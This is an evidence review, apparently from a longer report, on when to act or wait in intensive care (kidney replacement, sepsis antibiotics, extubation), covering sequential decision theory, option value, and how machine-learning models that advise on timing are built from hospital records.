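Only the comparison between AKIKI's complete early and delayed groups is randomized. Mortality was 48.5% in the early group, 37.1% among delayed patients who never had treatment, and 61.8% among delayed patients who did. The delayed patients who needed treatment were sicker from the start, so these differences don't show that treatment, or late treatment, is dangerous.

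#### What waiting costs

*A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* estimates the difference in mortality in STARRT-AKI at 0.13 percentage points, with an interval extending 3.3 points in one direction and 3.4 in the other. If 100 patients wait, about 30 avoid the treatment, and the interval includes anything from about 3 fewer deaths to 3 more. That range is wide for an outcome as serious as death, but the result does not favor starting early.

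Early treatment also did some harm. In STARRT-AKI, 23.0% of the accelerated group had an adverse event, compared with 16.5% of the standard group, although Bagshaw and colleagues note that they looked mainly for events related to the treatment. In AKIKI, 10% of the early group had a bloodstream infection from the catheter, twice the rate in the delayed group. Most worryingly, 10.4% of survivors in STARRT-AKI's accelerated group still needed dialysis at 90 days, compared with 6.0% in the standard group. The smaller French trials did not show this. In AKIKI, 2% of the early group and 5% of the delayed group needed dialysis at day 60, a difference that could be due to chance.

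One trial, ELAIN, did favor an early start. It treated 231 mostly surgical patients at a single center, and *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* describes a significant reduction in deaths. The protocol for a later trial, *The Artificial Kidney Initiation in Kidney Injury 2 (AKIKI2)*, offers a likely explanation: almost 75% of ELAIN's patients already had too much fluid in the body or worsening fluid in the lungs. Most specialists treat severe fluid in the lungs as an emergency, so waiting may no longer have been reasonable for many of these patients.

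Waiting in these trials required repeated blood tests, agreed triggers for starting treatment and a dialysis machine nearby. In IDEAL-ICU, 17% of the delayed group needed emergency dialysis before the 48 hours had passed. In AKIKI, the median time from a trigger to treatment was 4.7 hours. A hospital that could not respond that quickly should not assume that waiting would be equally safe.

A longer wait isn't always better, either. AKIKI 2 took 278 patients who had already reached the limits on urine or urea and randomized some of them to wait even longer. NHS's *Comparison of two delayed strategies for renal replacement therapy initiation* summarizes the result as no benefit and potential harm.

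Doctors face the same choice before every dialysis session. The Bottom Line's *LIBERATE-D* describes a trial of 220 stable patients already on dialysis. Half had three sessions a week, and half had a session only when test results or their doctor's judgement indicated that they needed one. By discharge, 64.2% of the second group had recovered their kidney function, compared with 50.5% of those on the fixed schedule. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a planned adjustment, so it is promising but unconfirmed. The trial does show that the patients who waited needed far fewer sessions, 1.8 a week instead of 3.1.

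### Antibiotics for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and antibiotics are the treatment whose timing matters most. Most of the evidence is observational because randomizing patients to a delay is ethically difficult. *Sepsis Stewardship* describes the influential 2006 study by Kumar, in which survival among 2,154 patients with septic shock fell by an average of 7.6% for every hour of delay.

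More recent estimates are smaller and depend heavily on how ill the patient is. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) reports a study by Rhee and colleagues of 99,667 hospital visits for suspected infection. Mortality rose by 1.5 percentage points with each hour of delay among patients in shock, but did not rise among patients without shock as a whole. The researchers also divided patients by NEWS2, an early warning score, supplemented with laboratory results. Among patients without shock who scored 7 or more, mortality rose by 0.4 percentage points per hour. This increase did not show in the average for all patients without shock because many of them had low scores, and delay made no measurable difference for low scorers.

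Other studies broadly agree that severity matters. *Pre-referral antibiotics and mortality among adults with sepsis* (2026) linked antibiotics given before transfer in rural Thailand to a much lower risk of death in patients with septic shock, but found no benefit in those without shock. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* found that the likelihood of infection also matters. Patients with probable sepsis did better with antibiotics in the first hour whatever their risk of shock, while those with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock did equally well when antibiotics were delayed.

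Two results do not fit this pattern. EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk* describes an analysis in which treatment after the first hour doubled the odds of death, even in patients without low blood pressure. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* found no effect from each hour of delay in 2,215 patients, including those in shock. For patients in shock, its upper limit for the hourly increase in the odds of death was 12% under one definition and 5% under another. Both are below the 15% that Rhee and colleagues found, so small numbers alone do not explain the conflict. Doctors also tend to treat the most obviously ill patients first, which makes early treatment look worse than it is. A Dutch trial randomized patients to receive early antibiotics from ambulance crews or not, and 8% died in each group.

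Treating everyone quickly means treating some people who have no infection. *Impact of Reducing Time-to-Antibiotics on Sepsis Mortality, Antibiotic Use, and Adverse Events* (Donnelly, Seelye and colleagues, 2024) used records of 1.56 million hospitalized patients to simulate halving the time to antibiotics for sepsis. For each death averted, 1 to 180 more patients received antibiotics and up to 7 more adverse events occurred. These numbers depended on how common sepsis was and how far the faster prescribing spread to people without an infection.

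These figures allow a rough estimate of the action threshold. If Donnelly and colleagues' two upper figures describe the same type of hospital, about 4% of the extra patients have an adverse event. Suppose that such an event is as harmful as a 5-point increase in the risk of death. A needless course of antibiotics then does 0.2 points of harm. For a three-hour delay, Rhee and colleagues' estimates give:

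| | Harm of waiting 3 hours | Cost ratio | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock | 4.5 points | 22.5 | 0.04 |
| High score, no shock | 1.2 points | 6 | 0.14 |
| Low score | None measured | Near 0 | Near 1 |

The true thresholds in the first two rows are probably lower, because the hourly figures average over everyone treated for suspected infection, including people who turned out not to have one. The low-score row relies on a study that did not detect an association, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that delay is safe.

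The SCCM guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour for septic shock, even when infection is only possible. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within 3 hours if the concern remains. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they suggest withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient. The panel rated the evidence for all of these recommendations as very low certainty. *Evaluating and managing risk of severe illness or death*, from NICE, the UK's health guidance body, similarly lets clinicians consider deferring antibiotics for up to 3 hours in patients at moderate risk, and tells them to use the time to look for a more specific diagnosis. The 3-hour limit serves as a review time, when clinicians must reconsider a decision to wait.

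### Four things that move the balance

The evidence favors waiting to start kidney replacement therapy but giving antibiotics quickly in septic shock, though both are escalations. Blood tests usually give warning of kidney failure, and treatment started after the warning still works. Septic shock can kill within hours, and a later dose of antibiotics can't make up for the delay. An advisor that used the same ratio of early to late harm for every escalation would therefore get the timing of at least one of these treatments wrong.

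Whether staff can undo the action matters too, as does who bears the harm. The table compares the decisions on all four points.

| | Weaning: removing the tube | Discharge from intensive care | Escalation: kidney replacement without an emergency | Escalation: antibiotics in septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can the patient worsen? | Within minutes or hours of a failed extubation; over days if the tube stays in | Over hours or days after leaving; slowly while staying | Over hours or days, usually with warning from blood tests | Within hours |
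| Does a late rescue work? | Often, but 20–30% of reintubated patients die | Often not; about 19–49% of readmitted patients die | Usually, if staff watch for triggers and respond quickly | Only partly; each hour lost appears to add deaths |
| Can staff undo the action? | Yes, but reintubation is hard on the patient | Yes, if a bed is still free | They can stop treatment, but not reverse an infection or lasting kidney damage | They can stop the drug, but not reverse side effects |
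| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the patient | The patient if it is too early; often someone else if it is too late | Mostly the patient | The patient if it is late; others too if needless use spreads resistance |

None of these trials tested moving a deteriorating ward patient into intensive care, but the same points apply provisionally. If the patient could worsen within hours and rescue on the ward is unreliable, the threshold for moving him should be low, because staff can easily move him back. If the unit has one bed left, the threshold should be higher, because moving him may deny the bed to someone sicker. If he is stable and staff can check him every hour, waiting for the next set of readings risks much less harm.

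## Calculating whether to act now or wait

Estimates of the two harms are enough to set a threshold for a decision made only once. A team that can decide again tomorrow also needs to calculate whether the information it will gain by then is worth another day's harm. The method began with weapons testing in the 1940s. Economists later reached much the same calculation by thinking about land and factories, and doctors by thinking about diagnostic tests.

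### Wald's stopping rule

Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* retells a story from the economist's memoirs about how the US Navy tested which of two projectile designs was better during the Second World War. The usual method was to fix the number of test firings in advance, perhaps 1,000, and compare the designs at the end. A Navy captain complained that this was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often tell which design was better long before the last round. Friedman and a colleague could not turn the complaint into a method, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

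*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gave the tester three choices after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or observe again. The tester keeps a running total of how strongly the results favor one hypothesis over the other, and stops when the total passes an upper or lower limit. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

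*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) compares Wald's test with a fixed-length test in an idealized model of a steady signal hidden in noise. When both error rates are limited to 5%, Wald's test needs 51% fewer observations on average. The saving is always between 36% and 75% when the two limits are equal, but it can fall almost to zero when they differ.

In medicine, the two allowed error rates should usually differ. Suppose a test may wrongly clear only 1% of patients who are unready for extubation, but may hold back 10% of those who are ready. The paper's formulas show a reduction in observations of about 66% for unready patients and 41% for ready ones. Ready patients need more observations because it takes stronger evidence to clear someone than to hold them back.

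Wald's test doesn't specify how to choose the error limits. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) instead started with losses, assigning one to each inappropriate action and another to continued observation. At every stage, the decision-maker either takes a final action or accepts the loss from observing further, a choice very similar to the one a hospital team makes each morning.

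### The rule as a recursion

The best choice comes from comparing two amounts:

Cost of the best choice today = the smaller of

- the expected cost of acting now
- the cost of the delay + the expected cost of the best choice tomorrow

The cost of tomorrow's best choice has the same form and depends on the day after, and so on, so the rule is recursive. One can solve it by working backward one day at a time from a last day on which the team must make a final choice. Each step finds the best choice for everything the team might know by that day.

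Coleman solves an example with two possible final choices, where a wrong choice carries a penalty of 2. If each further observation carries a penalty of 0.2, the decision-maker should keep observing while the probability of the first hypothesis is between 0.35 and 0.57. Doubling the penalty for each observation narrows that range to 0.41–0.54, so the decision-maker chooses sooner and with less evidence.

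### An extubation decision in numbers

Suppose a team can remove a patient's breathing tube today or wait for another test tomorrow. The costs here are illustrative:

- Waiting a day costs 1.
- A failed extubation costs 10, the working value from the comparison of harms above.
- A further course of ventilation costs 3, whether or not the patient needed it, and afterwards the tube comes out safely.

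Tomorrow's test flags 80% of patients who are unready to breathe on their own and 10% of those who are ready. The team will start the further course if the test flags the patient and extubate him if it doesn't.

Let u be the chance that the patient is unready. Extubating today costs 10 if he is unready and nothing if he is ready, so its expected cost is 10u. The cost of waiting also depends on which he is:

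If he is unready: 1 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 10) = 5.4

If he is ready: 1 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3

Expected cost of waiting = 5.4u + 1.3(1 − u) = 1.3 + 4.1u

The two choices have the same loss when 10u = 1.3 + 4.1u, which gives u = 0.22. At u = 0.20, the loss is 2.00 for extubating and 2.12 for waiting, so the team should extubate today. At u = 0.30, the loss is 3.00 for extubating and 2.53 for waiting, so the team should wait.

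Suppose that no informative test is coming. Waiting a day doesn't help, because the team will know no more tomorrow than today. The only alternative to extubation is then the further course, which carries a loss of 3, so extubation is right up to u = 0.30. The team should therefore extubate a patient with u = 0.25 today unless an informative test is coming, in which case it should keep the tube in for another day.

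These limits correspond to a 78% chance of success with the test and 70% without it. Both are well below the 90.9% that the one-shot formula gives for the same 10-to-1 ratio. That formula compares a failed extubation with only one unnecessary day of ventilation, and it assigns no penalty to the further ventilation that an unready patient needs anyway.

### Testing and treatment thresholds

The team could also start the further course today without waiting for the test. Pauker and Kassirer describe this three-way choice for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher test-treatment threshold, and let a test decide if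 it is between the two.

In the extubation case, being unready corresponds to the disease, the further course to the treatment, and the day's delay to the harm of the test. The testing threshold is 0.22. Waiting is less harmful than starting the further course as long as 1.3 + 4.1u is below 3, so the test-treatment threshold is 0.41.

| Chance he is unready (u) | Extubate today | Start further course today | Wait for the test | Option value of waiting | Best choice |
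|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0 | Extubate |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 0.88 | Extubate |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.53 | 1.47 | Wait |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 1.06 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.35 | 0.65 | Further course |
| 0.70 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0 | Further course |

The option value is the cost of the lower-cost final choice today minus the cost of waiting, excluding the day's delay. Waiting is worthwhile when the option value is more than 1, the cost of a day's delay. The option value peaks at 1.47, where the two final choices cost the same and the team has the most to gain from learning which is right. If a day's delay cost 1.5, the team should never wait for this test.

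The thresholds depend heavily on the harms assumed. The defensible range for the harm of a failed extubation was 5 to 30 unnecessary days. At 5, the test is never worth a day's wait, and the team should extubate up to u = 0.60. At 30, the team should wait whenever u is between 0.06 and 0.21. A patient with u = 0.15 should therefore come off the ventilator today if the harm is 5 or 10, but wait if it is 30. An advisor can run the calculation across the range and tell the team whether the recommendation changes.

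*Extubation decisions with predictive information for mechanically ventilated patients in ICU* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of recursion to hospital records. According to Jones, writing for Singapore Management University, the records cover 5,566 admissions to a heart and chest intensive care unit in Singapore. The paper's method adds a forecast of how much continued ventilation would affect the patient. It reduced extubation failures by up to 20.3% and time in intensive care by up to 3.4% compared with the best policy without the forecast. Both figures are estimates of what would have happened, based on past records.

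The forecast was most useful for finding patients who would benefit from staying on the ventilator longer. A simple prediction of failure can't identify them, because it gives the same high risk to a patient who needs one more day and to a patient whose extubation would fail whether it happened today or tomorrow.

### Why keeping a choice open has value

If the probability u is 0.30 today, there is a 31% chance that tomorrow's test will flag the patient and raise u to 0.77, and a 69% chance that it won't and u will fall to 0.09. Weighted by their chances, those two results still average 0.30. The test is valuable because the team will act differently in the two cases.

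Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, makes the same point about a small language model that must decide partway through a task whether to hand it over to a larger model. Shaikh compares this decision to an option on a stock, which is worth something even when nobody expects the price to rise. He also proves that the extra loss from using estimated probabilities depends on how badly calibrated they are. In the extubation case, a model that estimates u at 0.30 when the true value is 0.15 would keep the patient on the ventilator for a day that the test doesn't justify.

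Economists arrived at option value through decisions that nobody could reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area now or preserve it for the time being. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. The future benefits of developing and preserving are uncertain now, but the planner will know them by the start of the second period. A planner who ignores this compares the average benefits and picks the larger. A planner who keeps the land undeveloped can find out the actual benefits and then pick. The gain from doing so is:

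Option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over every situation that might turn out to be true. Picking the better choice in each situation does at least as well, on average, as picking one choice in advance for all of them, so the option value is never negative.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

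Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800, makes one widget a year forever, and has no other use. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year the price will permanently be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of $300, so it passes the usual accounting rule. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

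Pindyck calls the $86 difference the value of the flexibility. That figure already accounts for the cost of delay. Building the factory a year later regardless of the price would lower its value by about $27, so the option to wait is worth about $114 before subtracting that loss. The entire $114 comes from not building the factory if the price falls. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the year of lost sales would outweigh the protection against a low price.

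Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher shows that their option value has the same formula as Arrow and Fisher's. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the resulting rule that a firm should invest only when it would lose more by delaying the project than it would gain from the information it gets by waiting. The table compares the same two quantities for an extubation, the loss of 1 from waiting a day and the option value.

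### When waiting has no option value

Fisher writes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. If no test is due and nobody expects to learn anything new from the patient's condition, the option value is zero.

It is also zero when a result is coming but couldn't change the choice. In the extubation case, this happens when u is below about 0.05 or above about 0.66. If a patient's chance of being unready starts at 0.05 and the test flags him, it rises only to 0.30, and the team should still extubate him. If it starts at 0.70 and the test doesn't flag him, it falls only to 0.34, and he should still have the further course. An advisor can check any advice to wait by asking which result would change the plan. If none would, the only reason left to wait is that the patient may get better.

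A better test increases the option value of waiting, but *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. A perfect test tomorrow would reduce the cost of waiting to 1 + 3u, which is lower than the cost of extubating now only when u is above 0.14. With these costs, no test can justify waiting a day if the patient has more than an 86% chance of success.

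Waiting can also help because the patient may recover, even if the team learns nothing. Suppose there is no test, but half of unready patients will become ready overnight. Waiting a day and then extubating has an expected loss of 1 + 5u, which is lower than the 10u from extubating now when u is above 0.20. In the kidney replacement trials, waiting had both benefits, because some patients' kidneys recovered and blood tests showed which patients still needed treatment. An advisor needs to estimate the chance of recovery and the value of new information separately, because either may be enough to justify waiting.

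Sometimes acting is the only way to get the information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information about the future arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption fits a laboratory result that is already on its way, but a team can observe a patient's response to a drug only by giving the drug. Moving a ward patient to a bed with continuous monitoring also produces readings that waiting on the ward would not. When staff can easily undo an action and will learn a lot from it, the value of information is a reason to act now.

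### When more information stops being worth the delay

In the extubation case, a team that has waited a day for one test should not wait another day for a second test of the same quality. Waiting is best only when u is between 0.22 and 0.41, and the first test moves u out of that range. It raises u to at least 0.69 if it flags the patient and lowers it to 0.14 or less if it doesn't.

Other tests are weaker, and several may be worth waiting for. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* examines a choice between one option of known value and another whose value the decision-maker learns from repeated noisy readings. After j readings, the most that one more can add to the expected value of the choice is:

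σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is the typical error of a single reading. Suppose σ is 10, each reading takes a day, a day costs 1, and carrying out the decision costs nothing. The second reading can add at most 2.8, the third 1.6, the fourth 1.2 and the fifth 0.9. The fifth is not worth a day, and neither is any later one. The paper proves more generally that a planner can ignore all readings after a certain number, provided that they are equally noisy and that carrying out the decision costs less than waiting for one more reading.

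This result applies to questions whose answer stays the same, such as whether a particular infection is bacterial. A patient's readiness to breathe unaided can change overnight, so a reading tomorrow can provide information that no number of readings today could. The limit on repeated testing is therefore not a reason to stop monitoring someone who may get worse.

### Options that expire

The team often loses options by waiting, which the calculation so far has left out. Pindyck mentions a mineral lease that is about to run out and a market that a competitor may enter first. The case for waiting is weaker when a firm has less time and when each delay costs it more.

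Suppose that a fifth of ready patients would deteriorate overnight, perhaps from a new infection, and then need the further course of ventilation. The expected loss from waiting rises from 1.3 + 4.1u to 1.84 + 3.56u. The team should then wait only when u is between 0.29 and 0.33, instead of between 0.22 and 0.41. A modest chance of losing the opportunity therefore removes most of the range in which waiting is best, even though the test is as good as before.

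Waiting can itself be irreversible. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines the value of delay in terms of an irreversible commitment, but notes that the benefits a decision-maker gives up may be irreversible as well as the costs. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the planner keeps the choice open by doing nothing. When a ward patient is deteriorating, however, staff may be unable to undo the effects of waiting, so the same reasoning favors moving him to intensive care now. An advisor that applied "wait when the action is irreversible" as a fixed rule would miss this, because it would check whether acting is reversible but not whether waiting is.

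Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions in which information improves from stage to stage while some options disappear for good. They prove that if the information gained by waiting is worth at least as much as the loss from delay, the decision-maker need only consider whether to take an option that is about to expire or let the current stage end. Options that will still be available can wait. Letting an expiring option lapse may also be the best choice.

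The researchers tested the idea on a simulated stock-ordering problem. A cheap supplier stopped taking orders before the demand forecast was updated, and a more expensive one stayed open afterwards. A learning program that put off all orders from the expensive supplier did better than one that could order from both at the start. They then added a surcharge for late orders. When it exceeded about 0.54 per unit, placing some orders with the expensive supplier early became better than postponing them all.

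A hospital team might have to decide at six in the evening whether to move a ward patient to intensive care. The last intensive care bed will probably go to someone else by midnight, but staff can repeat his blood tests in either place, so the team should decide about the bed first. If a result due at eight would settle that decision, waiting for it may be reasonable, but waiting until the morning round would probably mean he stays on the ward by default because the bed is gone.

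### When the odds themselves are unknown

All of these calculations require probabilities. A team may instead have several plausible models that disagree, perhaps because the hospital has treated few similar patients. Economists call this ambiguity. One cautious response is to judge each choice by its worst result under any of the models. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2019) describes the usual finding that ambiguity leads people to act sooner than they would if they knew the odds.

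*Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) shows that whether to act now or wait depends on what is uncertain. In the paper's setting, acting later is better, provided it happens before a deadline that could arrive at any time. If only the deadline is uncertain, a decision-maker guarding against the worst case acts as soon as one model of the deadline favors acting, even if all the others favor waiting.

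Suppose doctors are choosing an antibiotic for a patient who may go into shock. On a scale of 0 to 10, treatment is worth 6 now and 7 in an hour, when more test results are in, but 0 if shock comes first. The chance of shock within the hour is 5% under one model, which makes waiting worth 6.65, and 20% under another, which makes waiting worth 5.60. An advisor that gives the models equal weight values waiting at 6.13 and recommends it, while one that guards against the worst case recommends treating now, because 5.60 is less than 6.

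If the models also disagree about how much good the action would do, the same caution can cause repeated delay. Suppose the bacteria resist common drugs under one model. Treatment is worth 4 points now and gains 1 point an hour as tests identify a better drug, and the chance of shock is 5% an hour. Under the other model, common drugs work but the infection is moving fast. Treatment is worth 8 points now and gains half a point an hour, and the chance of shock is 30% an hour.

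| Hours already waited | Treat now: resistant / fast | Wait one more hour: resistant / fast | Worst case, treating now | Worst case, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 / 8.00 | 4.75 / 5.95 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 5.00 / 8.50 | 5.70 / 6.30 | 5.00 | 5.70 |
| 2 | 6.00 / 9.00 | 6.65 / 6.65 | 6.00 | 6.65 |

Each time, waiting has the better worst case, so the advisor recommends it three hours in a row. If the infection is moving fast, there is a 66% chance that the patient has gone into shock by then. The advisor has also abandoned its original plan, which was to wait exactly one hour because that gave the best guaranteed result. Planning to wait two hours guaranteed only 4.41. But once the first hour has passed without shock, the advisor compares the options again and ignores the risk already taken.

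Auster and Kellner also consider a decision-maker who foresees this. In the example, such an advisor would treat after one hour. Waiting one more hour would look better at that point, but the advisor knows it would then wait again, and waiting until the third hour guarantees only 4.66 instead of 5. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, find a similar pattern in Wald's problem. A decision-maker guarding against the worst case tends to gather too much information when uncertainty is modest, but may stop too early when uncertainty is high because it would otherwise gather far too much later.

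An advisor built on worst cases could therefore recommend acting too soon or waiting too long, and its developers can't assume that caution makes it safe. It is better to run the recursion under each plausible model and see whether the recommended choice changes. If it does, someone has to decide how much weight each model deserves. If the team waits, it can set a review time and agree in advance what it will do then, so that it doesn't put the decision off again for the same reasons.

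## Building models that advise on timing and trying them in hospitals

To decide whether to wait, a team needs to know how the patient will probably do if it acts now and if it acts later. Developers usually estimate both outcomes from hospital records, which show when clinicians acted but not when they should have.

### What hospital records leave out

Suppose a patient came off the ventilator on Thursday and did well. He might have done just as well on Wednesday, but we can't know because nobody tried. Liu, Cuevas-Asturias and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-phase machine learning framework for paediatric ventilator liberation*, point out that we can't tell from records whether a patient wasn't ready or was ready but overlooked by staff. If a developer labels Wednesday "not ready" because the tube stayed in, the model will learn to copy the team's timing, and it will look accurate even if the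 team habitually extubates a day late.

Escalation models have the same problem. A developer who wants to predict which ward patients will deteriorate may use transfers to intensive care as a stand-in. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* describes an earlier model of this kind and notes that transfers also depend on doctors' judgement, staffing and how full the intensive care unit is. A model trained to predict transfers therefore partly predicts whether a bed is free, as well as whether the patient will deteriorate.

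Treatment habits also differ between hospitals. *A comprehensive ML-based Respiratory Monitoring System for Physiological Monitoring & Resource Planning* (Hüser, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built from more than 55,000 admissions to a Swiss intensive care unit. Adding drug treatments to the inputs slightly improved its predictions of respiratory failure in the Swiss hospital, but that version transferred poorly to a hospital in Amsterdam. The researchers traced the problem to three types of drug that the two hospitals used differently, and left medication out of the main version.

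Successful treatment can also make a real warning sign look harmless. The University of Washington's hospitals use a checklist to rate the risk of extubation failure, and patients rated high risk get extra assessment and monitoring. *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes* (Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checklist rated about half of patients as high risk, but their failure rate was similar to that of the other patients. Either the checklist doesn't work or the extra care prevented some failures, and the records alone can't show which.

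### Predicting the outcome of acting now

In the simplest design, the developer collects records of past patients who had their breathing tubes removed. The records include measurements from just before each extubation and whether it failed, meaning the patient needed the tube again, usually within 48 hours. The model learns which measurements were associated with failure. Given a new patient's measurements, it estimates the probability that extubation would fail now.

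Researchers usually judge these models by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who failed extubation than to one who succeeded. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Bakos, Szabó and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients*, reviewed 26 studies published up to late 2024 and found AUCs from 0.59 to 0.98. The pooled AUC was 0.88 for conventional machine learning and 0.85 for deep learning, which uses large neural networks. A common bedside index, based on how fast and shallow a patient's breathing is, scored 0.58, though the interval around that estimate was very wide.

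Those averages probably overstate how well the models perform. Only five of the 26 studies tested a model on patients from outside the data used to build it. The share of extubations that failed ranged from 5.1% to 34.4%, so the prediction tasks also varied widely in difficulty. The choice of patients can change a model's score. Chaiken and colleagues' model scored 0.796 when they included everyone who had spent at least an hour on the ventilator, but 0.752 when they required at least 24 hours. Many short-stay patients are recovering from surgery and very few of them fail extubation, so a model can score higher by ranking them as safe, even though clinicians rarely need help with those patients.

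Newer models use information that older ones couldn't. Chaiken and colleagues had a small language model read respiratory therapists' notes for details such as a weak cough or thick secretions, then fed the results into a simple statistical model. This raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.752, a small gain that could be due to chance. They also calculated that to cut the failure rate from 20% to 5%, the model would have to catch about 74% of failures. It would then also flag 34% of the patients who would have succeeded, compared with 40% for a basic version without the notes or drug doses.

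Whether that is accurate enough depends on the harms. Out of 100 patients, the model would delay extubation for about 15 who would have failed and 27 who would have been fine. The worked extubation example assigned 10 units of harm to a failed extubation and 3 to a further course of ventilation. Delaying extubation for all 42 patients therefore causes 126 units of harm and prevents 150, so the advice is slightly better than extubating everyone. If a failed extubation causes only 5 units, the same advice does more harm than good. Both results assume that further ventilation makes every later extubation safe, which favors the model.

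Chen and colleagues' model also ranked patients far better than the bedside index, with an AUC of 0.861 against 0.637 in the same hospital. But most of its warnings were false alarms, because few extubations fail after a successful breathing trial.

This design also has a limit that better data on the same patients won't fix. The model was trained only on patients whom clinicians had already chosen to extubate, and it estimates what happens if the team extubates today. Advice on timing also requires an estimate of what will happen if the team waits.

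### Forecasting readiness some hours ahead

A second design starts earlier, while the patient still needs the ventilator, and predicts whether the patient will come off it soon. Liu and colleagues built one model of this kind and one of the simpler kind from the same records, so the two are easy to compare. The records cover 3,815 periods of ventilation in two London children's intensive care units from 2013 to 2022. Both models are neural networks that carry information forward from hour to hour.

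| | Forecasting model | Nowcasting model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this child come off the ventilator successfully within 12 hours? | If staff remove the tube now, will the child need it again within 48 hours? |
| Examples | 290,156 hourly time points, 14.5% of them within 12 hours of a successful extubation | 3,815 extubations, 8.3% of them failures |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Amount of history that worked best | 24 hours | 1 hour |
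| When the average risk score first fell below 0.5, in successful cases | About 12 hours before extubation | About 70 hours before extubation |

When the researchers ran the nowcasting model throughout each child's stay, it signalled readiness almost three days before staff removed the tube (last row). This is probably because all of its training examples came from the moment of extubation, when clinicians already thought the child was fit. It had learned to tell slightly risky extubations from safe ones among children who were nearly all ready, but its training examples included no children who were still three days from being ready. Many hospital models are of this type, so a hospital that displays one continuously, instead of consulting it after a breathing trial, risks the same mistake.

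Some of those children may also have been ready early. The researchers call the 70-hour signal an error because it came long before staff acted, but nobody tried removing the tubes at that point. Half of all the children also spent less than 66 hours on the ventilator, so the average at 70 hours covers only those whose stays were longer than usual.

The forecasting model's apparently perfect timing deserves the same caution. Its training labels mark the 12 hours before each successful extubation as the time of readiness, so a forecast that falls below 0.5 about 12 hours ahead shows that the model learned the labels. If staff in London tended to extubate too late, the forecast will be late too. The fixed 0.5 cut-off also doesn't account for the harms of acting early or late. The forecast is still useful for planning because it can prompt staff to reduce sedation and schedule a breathing trial.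 A failed breathing trial does far less harm than a failed extubation.

Developers can avoid copying clinicians' timing by defining readiness with explicit criteria. Hüser and colleagues did this in the Swiss system, using a score based on established clinical signs and a cut-off chosen by an experienced doctor. The model then predicts when a patient will meet the criteria, whether or not staff act on them, but its advice can be no better than the criteria. Collecting different data would be more reliable. If a unit gives every eligible patient a breathing trial each morning, even when doctors expect the patient to fail, its records will show who could pass on days when nobody would otherwise have checked. The PROMIZING trial did something similar with scheduled tests, which found ready patients whom clinicians had missed.

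### Learning a policy from old records

The third design aims to recommend an action directly. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time. A program can learn a game by trying moves, but in intensive care it has to learn from how clinicians treated past patients, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

The developer divides each patient's stay into steps, perhaps of an hour. Every step has a state (the patient's readings), an action (what staff did) and a reward. The program then estimates the value of each action in each state:

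Value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action at the next step

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is the recursion for deciding whether to wait, except that the program estimates the consequences from records instead of calculating them from stated probabilities. The resulting policy picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

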